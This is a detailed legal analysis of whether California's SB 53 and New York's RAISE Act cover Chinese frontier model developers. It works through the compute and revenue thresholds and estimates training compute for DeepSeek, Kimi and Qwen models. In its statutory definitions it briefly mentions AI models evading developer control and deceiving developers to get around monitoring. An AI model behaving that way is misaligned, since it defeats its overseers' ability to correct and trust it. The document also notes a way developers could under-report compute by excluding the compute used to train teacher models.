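# Whether California's and New York's frontier AI laws reach Chinese model developers

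## What the two laws require, and of whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both are mainly disclosure laws. A company that trains a very large model must publish some facts about it and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the company is also rich, it must publish and follow a plan for keeping its models from contributing to a catastrophe. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

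Suppose a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba releases a strong new model. People in San Francisco and New York use it through the company's app, and programmers in both cities download copies. Does either law bind the developer?

California's and New York's frontier AI laws might apply to a Chinese model developer, since neither has a nationality test. Whether they apply depends on how much computing went into the model, the previous year's revenue of the company and its affiliates, and the model's connection to the state.

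### The definitions

SB 53's definitions are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, has the full text. To count as a foundation model under the law, an AI model must have broad training data, be meant to produce general output, and be capable of adaptation to many different tasks. Familiar chatbots and coding models easily fit this definition. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

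The count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model, even though neither run exceeds the threshold alone.

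The definition depends on the computing power used in training, not on what the model can do, so it can cover a mediocre model and exclude a better one trained with less. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. The choice to define models by training compute matters more for Chinese developers than any other in the text, because they often work with less computing power than their American rivals.

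A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training of" one, and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the definition of one. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when training starts, possibly months before anyone outside the company can use the model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries.

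New York's definitions are in section 1420 of its General Business Law. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) has the same definitions as the California text, in nearly the same words and with the same two numbers. The similarity is deliberate, as the history below explains. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, a copy the site last checked on 14 November 2026, shows no change since April.

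New York's law defines "person", which SB 53's AI chapter does not. The definition covers individuals, firms, partnerships, companies, corporations and several other listed forms, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". It sets no condition about citizenship, place of incorporation or headquarters. A state-run research institute might argue that the word "nongovernmental" excludes it, but it is hard to see how a commercial company could use that argument.

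Neither law's coverage depends on where a model was trained. New York's scope clause limits the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and any one of these satisfies the clause. SB 53 has no such clause. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 does not expressly confine itself to developers based in California and "therefore may have extraterritorial application". This is only a possibility, because a statute that doesn't mention geography doesn't automatically apply worldwide. On New York, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises that the location of a company's headquarters does not by itself determine whether the law covers it.

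Two smaller features of the New York text also suggest that it reaches developers outside the state. Large developers must file a form giving the address of their principal place of business and, separately, the address of each office in New York State, which would be odd if the drafters had only local companies in mind. The exemption for academic research covers accredited colleges and universities in New York State, so a university in Beijing that trained a frontier model would not qualify.

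### The duties, by tier

Most of the duties depend on the term *catastrophic risk*. Both laws define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

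Developers have to report *critical safety incidents*, a narrower category than the name suggests. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and death or injury caused by loss of control over the model or by tampering with or theft of its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Wrong answers and ordinary outages don't count.

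| Duty | Who owes it | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | At or before release | At or before release |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of having reasonable grounds to believe so |
| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
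| Published frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts |
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | None | Filed with the state and renewed at least every two years |

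The lower tier's duties are light. A transparency report needs seven items: the developer's website, a way for a person to contact the developer, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A model card, the document developers commonly publish with a model, is enough if it contains all seven. The duty arises when the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. In both states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 also bars frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers. Morrison Foerster notes that the New York act has no such protection.

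The main requirement for large developers is a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. The company chooses the thresholds itself, and both laws then require it to comply with what it has written. Large developers must also add summaries of their risk assessments to each transparency report. Morrison Foerster call the two states' frameworks identical, and they nearly are, but a California framework describes how the company "approaches" the ten subjects, while a New York one describes "in detail" how it "handles" them. A regulator who found a framework too vague would therefore have slightly stronger grounds to object in New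 York.

Only New York requires a disclosure statement, and this may be the requirement a Chinese company would like least. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that contains the current text, requires a privately held large developer to list every person or entity that holds a beneficial stake of five percent or more, or held one in the previous five years. The developer must also name three contacts to answer official inquiries and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. Without a current statement on file, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

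Both laws reserve their main civil penalties for large frontier developers, so a company in the lower tier has duties but faces little penalty for neglecting them.

### How the texts came about, and which New York text to read

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic, a frontier developer, among the supporters and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. The state Senate gave final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill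 on 29 September.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that this process, known in New York as a chapter amendment, lets the governor negotiate changes to a bill with its sponsor and the legislative leaders. Those changes can range from technical fixes to something much larger, and here they were large. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment, S. 8828, addressed this by copying most of California's law. Lawmakers introduced it on 6 January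 2026, it cleared the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

S. 8828 repealed and replaced the entire 2025 article. The 2025 text covered developers based on how much their computing cost. An early January editorial note in National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) said that a $500 million revenue test would replace that threshold. This matters for Chinese companies because a developer that trains its models cheaply can still belong to a corporate group with very high revenue. The amendment also lowered the penalties and removed a clause on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

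Some sources still use the 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act, which has since been amended. An analysis by the law firm Jones Walker describes a distillation provision and a ban on retaliation against employees, neither of which is in the current article. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) shows the scope clause under its 2025 number, with an effective date of 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after Hochul's first signature. On paper, then, the 2025 text was in force for about a week before the amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027. Public.Law has the current definitions, but its page *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still lists the 2025 sections. The quickest way to tell the versions apart is by their section numbers. The 2025 article has six sections, 1420 to 1425, with the scope clause at 1424. The current article has ten, with the scope clause at 1425, as listed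 in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

News coverage of New York's RAISE Act leaves out the lower tier of developers. PYMNTS reports that the act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that it covers only large frontier developers. A Chinese start-up that has trained a frontier model and offers it in New York must provide the transparency report and the 72-hour incident reports however small its revenue, but this coverage implies that it has no obligations.

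New York has set up offices to administer and enforce the act. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, a unit of the Department of Financial Services, opened a registration portal in November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement on 17 November. The definitions in California's law may also change. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to all three by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a developer meets the definitions, which is very difficult in practice when a Chinese company publishes little about its training.

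### The order of the tests

National Law Review advises developers to write a coverage memorandum that records the model's classification, the computing assumptions, affiliate revenue, connections to New York and any exceptions. An outsider assessing a Chinese company needs much the same information, but should also record who holds the model's weights, which may be in American hands, and where the company's assets are, which is probably outside the United States. Checking compute first saves work, because neither state's law covers a model below the compute threshold.

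1. **Compute.** Did the company use more than 10^26 operations to train the model, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning included, or has it begun a run that it intends to be that large? If not, it owes nothing under either law for that model, however capable the model is.
2. **Revenue.** Did the company and its affiliates together take in more than 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year? The answer decides between the short list of duties and the long one.
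3. **Territory.** Does anyone develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in New York? For California, where the statute has no such clause, what connection to the state would a court require?
4. **Who released or modified the model.** When an American company runs a copy of a Chinese model, or retrains it first, which of the two is the frontier developer, and which of them deployed it?
5. **Enforcement.** Could a state attorney general bring the company before a court, and collect anything from it after winning? A company can meet every earlier test and still be out of reach here, with duties on paper that nobody can make it perform.

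## Estimating whether a Chinese model passes the compute threshold

Developers seldom publish the number of operations used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it from two figures that are easier to find: how many parameters the model uses for each piece of text, and how much text it was trained on. These estimates are rough, but they are mostly good enough for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, because V4-Pro falls short of the threshold of 10^26 operations by a factor of ten and the other two probably by a factor of about five.

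### The formula

The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token the model processes, every parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token.

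The formula should count only active parameters, the ones the model uses for any one token. All three models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which most parameters sit in separate blocks called experts and the model sends each token to only a few of them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and uses 49 billion of them for any one token. Putting the total into the formula gives 3.2 × 10^26, about three times the threshold and more than thirty times the correct figure.

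### Three models

V4-Pro is the easy case, because DeepSeek published both numbers. The company trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) = 9.7 × 10^24

That is just under a tenth of the threshold. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, comes to 2.5 × 10^24 operations, or a fortieth of the threshold.

Kimi K3's training compute is harder to estimate. Moonshot announced the model in July 2026 on the website of its chatbot, Kimi, saying that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from 腾讯科技, the technology news desk of the Chinese company Tencent, puts the number of active parameters at 104.2 billion. It adds that Moonshot has not disclosed the number of training tokens, the number or type of chips, or how many hours they ran.

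Even without K3's token count, we can calculate how many tokens Moonshot would have needed to reach 10^26 operations. Training K3 takes about 6.25 × 10^11 operations per token, so Moonshot would have needed 160 trillion tokens. That would be a very large number, nearly five times the 33 trillion DeepSeek used. With 33 trillion tokens, K3's total would be 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The amount of text in the world doesn't cap the token count, because a developer can train on the same text several times and every pass counts.

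Alibaba's case looks similar. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 95 billion active parameters out of 2.4 trillion but gives no token count. The model would have needed 175 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba Cloud gives a figure of 36 trillion for Qwen3-Max, an earlier model in the same line. If Alibaba used the same number for this model, the estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The card describes the open version, which Alibaba built on to make the commercial Qwen3.8-Max, adding features such as image input. The estimate excludes any training for those additions.

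| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion (published) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1,280 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion (published) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 340 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 160 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 175 trillion |

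American developers passed the line some time ago. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute, names Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data with an estimate above 10^26. It extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. On the figures in the table, K3 and Qwen3.8-Max each took about a fifth of the compute that would put them in that group. (Both are over 10^25, the figure in European law, which is a separate matter.)

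Differences in spending explain much of the gap. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one clean training run in which nearly all the computation is multiplication by the model's parameters. Real training involves more computation, and each thing the formula leaves out makes the true figure higher than the estimate.

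In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of a million tokens needs on the order of a trillion comparisons. The formula misses this computation, which is negligible for short texts but can be large for long ones. Chinese developers have put much of their engineering into reducing it. Moonshot replaced ordinary attention in 69 of K3's 93 layers with a kind whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. DeepSeek compresses the earlier text, and it began V4's training on stretches of about 4,000 tokens, moving up to a million in stages. The formula therefore misses less for these models than it would for a conventional design trained on equally long texts.

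Engineers also save memory by discarding some intermediate results from the forward pass and computing them again when needed. DeepSeek and Moonshot both do this for part of the model. If DeepSeek had repeated the whole forward pass, the six in the formula would become an eight, and V4-Pro's total would be 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Because DeepSeek repeated only part of it, the true figure is between that total and the one calculated with a six.

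DeepSeek's engineers describe sudden jumps in the error rate while training V4, after which they sometimes rolled the model back to an earlier saved state. The chips had already performed the operations that these rollbacks discarded.

Reinforcement learning may be the largest omission from this estimate. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on that token takes the usual six. For reinforcement learning to bring V4-Pro's total to 10^26 operations, DeepSeek would have had to generate and train on roughly 230 trillion tokens, about seven times as many as in the main run.

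Some training text also comes from other models. Generating ten trillion tokens of synthetic text with a model of V4-Pro's size would take about 10^24 operations, a tenth of what V4-Pro's training took.

K3 is probably below the threshold, but three assumptions together would put it above. If Moonshot used 66 trillion tokens, twice DeepSeek's number, training would have taken 4.1 × 10^25 operations. Repeating every forward pass would raise that to 5.5 × 10^25. If Moonshot then used as much compute again on reinforcement learning and other post-training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and K3 would be a frontier model. Each assumption is possible, but all three together are a lot to assume. For V4-Pro, the last two assumptions give only 2.6 × 10^25, which leaves little doubt that it is below the threshold.

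### Which operations count in law

Both laws count post-training as well as the main run. Beyond that the text gets harder to apply.

Rolled-back and repeated operations probably count, because the developer's chips performed them while training this model and neither law has an exception for wasted computation. It is less clear whether generating synthetic text counts. That involves running a model, which isn't training in the usual sense, but a regulator could argue that a developer who generates text solely to train on it has used that computing power to train.

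Failed experiments on other models look easiest to exclude, since they trained something else, but they use a lot of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to things like small-scale trials, synthetic data and unreleased models.

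Applying those shares to DeepSeek puts the compute behind V4-Pro between 4.3 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations. For K3, assuming 33 trillion training tokens, the range is 9.1 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26. A regulator who counted everything could therefore put K3 over the threshold and V4-Pro roughly at it. These are overestimates, because the shares measure dollars, and research work usually gets fewer operations out of a chip-hour than a final training run does. The shares also combine everything a company released over a year. Counting all of this compute is hard to justify under a definition based on the compute used to train a particular model. Still, the estimates show that a dispute about what to count could matter more than a dispute about how many tokens Moonshot used.

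#### Low-precision arithmetic

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. DeepSeek does much of its training in 8-bit format, and in post-training it prepares part of the model to run in 4-bit. A developer might want to count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, and engineers make such conversions when they compare efficiency. DeepSeek's report gives some comparisons in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", meaning operations converted to the 8-bit standard.

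The laws count "integer or floating-point operations" without reference to precision, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as one operation, like any other. This slightly disadvantages developers who are short of chips. For the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market, Denain and Wu assume a peak of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit format and 1.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit. A company that switches to 8-bit can therefore reach the threshold in two-thirds of the time on the same machines.

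#### Teacher models

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, after the main training run DeepSeek trained separate specialists from the V4 base model in mathematics, coding and other fields, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then used more than ten of these specialists as teachers for a single student model, which it released. The student generates text, the teachers compute the probabilities they would have given to each possible next token, and the student is trained to bring its own probabilities closer to theirs.

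It is unclear whether the compute used to train the teachers counts towards the student's total. DeepSeek trained the teachers only to make the student, so in an ordinary sense it used that compute to train the student. But none of the teachers' parameters end up in the student, and each teacher is arguably a separate model with its own total, made up of the base run plus its specialist training. The case is stronger for counting the operations that the teachers perform while the student is learning, because they are part of the student's own training run.

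Whether the teachers' compute counts makes no practical difference for V4-Pro. If each of ten teachers took a tenth as much compute as the base run, the total would double to 1.9 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26, each would need nearly as much as the base run. But a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could use this method to its advantage. It could use 6 × 10^25 operations on a base model and the same again on a set of teachers, and report only the first number. A court would then have to decide whether the teachers' compute counts, and there is little guidance in the text of either law.

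#### Runs that have not finished

A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Planning such a run isn't enough, and neither is starting a run that the company plans to stop at 5 × 10^25 operations.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters. Reuters' *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026) repeats the claim that the model was in pretraining, the main run on a large body of text, which typically lasts three to six months. Reuters could not verify the report and received no response from ByteDance. According to LatePost's *“大力出奇迹”！报道：字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，争取领先位置*, however, ByteDance was only in early discussions about a model with more than 5 trillion parameters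 and might never release it. Someone close to the team told LatePost that it was like a gamble. In November, 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, an article in the Chinese technology press, presented a new paper by Zeng Yan of ByteDance as the company's roadmap to 10 trillion parameters.

Neither news account gives an active parameter count, so any estimate has to assume one. V4-Pro uses about 3 percent of its parameters for each token, and K3 and Qwen3.8-Max use about 4 percent. At those rates, a 10-trillion-parameter model would have between 306 and 396 billion active parameters. Training it on 33 to 36 trillion tokens would take between 6 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 operations before any post-training, and it would reach the threshold at 42 to 54 trillion tokens. A 5-trillion-parameter model with K3's share of active parameters would need about 89 trillion tokens. So the model that the Financial Times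 described could plausibly pass the threshold, and the one LatePost described probably would not.

ByteDance is already a frontier developer in California if it has started a training run that it intends to exceed 10^26, but not if it is still planning one. The company's own plans would be the evidence of intent. For example, a document that set a target of 300 billion active parameters and 60 trillion tokens would settle the point, since the formula gives 1.08 × 10^26 for those numbers. A company that starts such a run and then abandons it may still be a frontier developer, because the definition depends on whether it initiated the training, though it would have no model to publish a transparency report about.

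### Distillation, and the clause that New York dropped

DeepSeek owns both the teacher and student models it uses for distillation. The political argument about distillation concerns a different practice, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. That developer gets only the text, without the probabilities that DeepSeek's engineers can read from their own teacher models, but the text is still valuable because it contains worked solutions from a model that cost far more to build.

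Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that K3 scores close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks but lags far behind them in mathematics and in a British test of cyber capabilities, and that both gaps could suggest distillation. The gaps could also have other causes. Some Chinese executives dislike distillation on commercial grounds. According to LatePost, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that it amounts to copying what Claude can already do and makes it hard ever to overtake Claude.

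Distillation hardly shows up in a compute count. Suppose each of those 13 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens. That makes 26 billion tokens, and training a model of V4-Pro's size on them takes 7.6 × 10^21 operations, less than a hundredth of one percent of the threshold. The computing that went into the American teacher doesn't carry over either. The laws add up what a developer applies to an earlier model, and a company that only reads Claude's answers has not modified Claude. (An American company that retrains a downloaded Chinese model is in a different position, since it does start from the earlier model's parameters.)

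The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act included a clause meant to close this gap. A model also counted as a frontier model if its developer produced it by distilling a frontier model, at a compute cost above $5 million. The act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. California's law never had such a clause, and New York removed its own in the 2026 amendment.

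It would have been a difficult clause to use. Suppose it were still there, and the attorney general wanted to apply it to a Chinese developer that an American company accuses of distillation. She would have to prove six things:

1. The teacher was itself a frontier model. This is the easy part, because the American company knows how much compute it used and would presumably hand over the records.
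2. The Chinese developer trained on the teacher's answers. The American company's logs show who asked what, and perhaps link the accounts to the developer. They don't show what happened to the answers afterwards, and companies also query competitors' models to test and compare them. The training data is on the developer's own machines. A model that calls itself Claude proves little: the testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often does, and Denain and Wu give this little weight because a model can pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web.
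3. The student was smaller than the teacher. American developers keep their parameter counts secret. The industry estimates that the Financial Times reported are about 5 trillion for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8 trillion for its Mythos 5. K3 would be smaller than either. ByteDance's 10-trillion-parameter model would be larger than both, and so outside the clause however much its developer had copied.
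4. The student had similar or equivalent capabilities. Moonshot itself concedes that K3 trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The weaknesses that make people suspect distillation would have been useful to the defence here.
5. The computing cost more than 5 million dollars.
6. The developer was large enough. The 2025 text put its duties only on companies that had spent more than 100 million dollars in total on computing to train frontier models.

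The fifth point can be worked out with Denain and Wu's method for converting operations into dollars. They assume that training runs at 15 to 35 percent of the chip's peak speed and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. On H800s in 8-bit format, V4-Pro's main run would have cost between $8 million and $36 million, which is above the $5 million line. V4-Flash's would have cost between $2 million and $9 million, so either side of a dispute could have found an expert to support it. Under the same assumptions, $5 million buys between 1.4 × 10^24 and 6.4 × 10^24 operations, so the clause would have lowered the threshold for distilled models to between a seventieth and a sixteenth of the ordinary one.

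These figures assume that the $5 million referred to all of the student's training, which is the more natural reading. If a court had counted only the training on the teacher's answers, the 26 billion tokens in the example would have cost less than $30,000, and the clause would have applied to nobody.

The sixth point might have kept a smaller company from counting as a large developer under the old text. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research and development compute in the year to September 2025. At 22.6 percent of that, its final training runs cost about $32 million, much of it for a video model. At that rate, MiniMax would have taken about three years to become a large developer, even if every model it trained had counted as a frontier model.

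### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check only one of the two numbers in the formula, the parameter count, and only if the developer publishes the weights. Qwen's model card lists 92 layers with 512 experts in each, and gives the dimensions of an expert. If each expert has the usual three matrices, the experts alone come to 2.37 trillion parameters, which fits the stated total of 2.4 trillion. Anyone who downloads the files can count the parameters directly. The files don't record how many tokens the model was trained on, and training on 160 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion doesn't change the model's size.

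Analysts have several ways to estimate compute when developers don't publish enough to calculate it. Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores, assuming that models with similar scores took similar amounts of training. This is reasonable on average but risky for Chinese models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's base version performs on a par with V4-Pro's, although it uses only 8 or 16 billion active parameters against 49 billion. Training it on the same 33 trillion tokens as V4-Pro would have taken 3.2 × 10^24 operations at the higher parameter count, a third of V4-Pro's total, but an analyst relying on scores would give both models the same estimate. Moonshot claims that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. If so, comparing K3 with older models would overstate its compute by about the same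 factor. Distillation also inflates these estimates because it raises scores while adding very few operations.

The number of chips a developer has gives another check. At a quarter of peak speed in 8-bit format, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 17,000 H800s for six months, or twice as many for three months. 腾讯科技 infers that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, has several thousand chips of this generation and lacks large installations of the next one. Five thousand H800s would deliver 3 × 10^25 operations in six months, which fits an estimate of around 2 × 10^25 for K3 and suggests that Moonshot's own chips could not reach 10^26 in that time. However, the chip count is itself a guess, and a company can also rent computing power. MiniMax, for example, does all its research and development on cloud services.

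Financial accounts are better evidence where they exist. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. At the prices above, a run of 10^26 operations on H800s would cost roughly 80 to 370 million dollars in 8-bit format. MiniMax spent 141 million dollars for the whole year and Z.ai spent 216 million, and these totals covered every experiment as well as every finished model. A frontier run by either company in that period was therefore very unlikely. But the filings covered only part of 2025 and are already old.

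Even with a company's accounts, estimates for a single model can be very uncertain. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 cost $18 million to train, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $51 million. If the estimate of K3's training compute were equally uncertain, with a central value of 2.1 × 10^25, the top of the range would be about 6 × 10^25, still below the threshold. If the central estimate were instead 6 × 10^25, nobody outside the company could tell whether the model passed the threshold.

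A model's absence from a list of large models is only weak evidence that it falls below the compute threshold. Epoch AI has made a special effort to find models developed in China, but acknowledges that its coverage of them may still be worse than its coverage of other models.

The laws supply very little of the missing information. None of the seven items in a transparency report is a compute figure, so even a Chinese developer that complied in full could keep the number to itself. A developer that believes it is below the threshold doesn't have to file anything or explain how it reached that view. California's Department of Technology could use its yearly recommendations to suggest an obvious change, which is to require developers to publish the token count. Until then, a Chinese company that has trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and one that has used 1.1 × 10^26 and ignored the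 law look the same to regulators in California and New York.

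## Working out whether the developer passes the revenue threshold

The revenue test determines how many duties a frontier developer has and whether a state can fine it for neglecting them. Alibaba's revenue is more than two hundred times the threshold. Moonshot fell short in 2025 but will probably pass on its 2026 revenue, which determines its status from 1 January 2027. DeepSeek's own sales are almost certainly too small, so whether it passes depends on whether a hedge fund with the same founder is its affiliate. The revenue test matters only if a company also passes the compute test, and there is no good evidence yet that any of the three does.

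### What counts as revenue, and whose

The threshold is $500 million in gross revenue for the preceding calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Gross revenue is a company's income from its business before costs, so a company that loses money every year can still pass. Neither law limits the figure to AI products or American customers. If a Chinese supermarket chain owned an AI developer, the chain's grocery sales would count. Money from investors doesn't count because it is capital, not revenue.

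A company's revenue in one year decides whether it counts as large for all of the next. Its 2025 revenue therefore sets its status for 2026, even if its sales grow quickly that year. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the first year of revenue that matters in New York is 2026.

The affiliate rule covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, but neither law defines the "control" that makes a company an affiliate. Federal securities rules define an affiliate in almost the same way, and they treat control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, contracts or other means. A court could well apply that test. Under it, an investor with 40 percent of the votes might control a company whose other shareholders are scattered, but might not control one whose founder holds the other 60 percent.

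The laws also give no rule for converting currencies. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the 2025 average that Denain and Wu use, the threshold is 3.6 billion yuan. The choice of rate would matter only for a company whose revenue is very close to the threshold.

### MiniMax and Z.ai, whose accounts are public

MiniMax is the easiest company to check because it is listed in Hong Kong, its financial year is the calendar year, and it reports in dollars. MiniMax (2026) announced revenue of $79.0 million for 2025, about a sixth of the threshold. Of this, $53.1 million came from its own AI products and $26.0 million from selling access to its models and other services to businesses.

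The test counts only actual revenue, but most figures in the news are the *annual recurring revenue*, or run rate, that companies often quote. This is roughly what they would earn in a year if sales continued at the current pace. ACN Newswire's *MiniMax官宣向AI平台型公司迈进 ARR超1.5亿美金夯实底盘* (2026), published the day after the results, gives MiniMax a run rate above $150 million for February 2026. That is nearly twice its 2025 revenue, but the two figures are consistent because the company was growing.

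By August MiniMax's run rate was $800 million, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026). If the run rate grew by a steady percentage each month from February to August and then stayed level until December, revenue for 2026 would be about $510 million, which is too close to the threshold for the estimate to be relied on. MiniMax published its 2025 results on 2 March. If it keeps to that timetable, outsiders won't know whether it counts as a large developer in 2027 until two months into that year.

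The same report gives Z.ai a run rate of $1.6 billion in August. Five months of sales at that rate come to about $670 million, so Z.ai would pass the threshold for 2026 even if it had sold nothing before August. Its annual accounts should confirm or correct this.

Revenue is a poor guide to what these companies can afford. MiniMax's $141 million compute bill for the year to September 2025 was far more than it earned in all of 2025, and investors paid the difference. A company with enough backing could therefore train a frontier model and still be below the revenue threshold. In AGORA's copy of the text, SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend a definition of "large frontier developer" that applies to "well-resourced" developers. That would give the department a reason to propose counting capital or spending as well.

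### Alibaba

Alibaba's financial year ends on 31 March, so its annual total doesn't match the calendar year. To get revenue for calendar 2025, we add the last quarter of the financial year that ended in March 2025 to the first three quarters of the next one.

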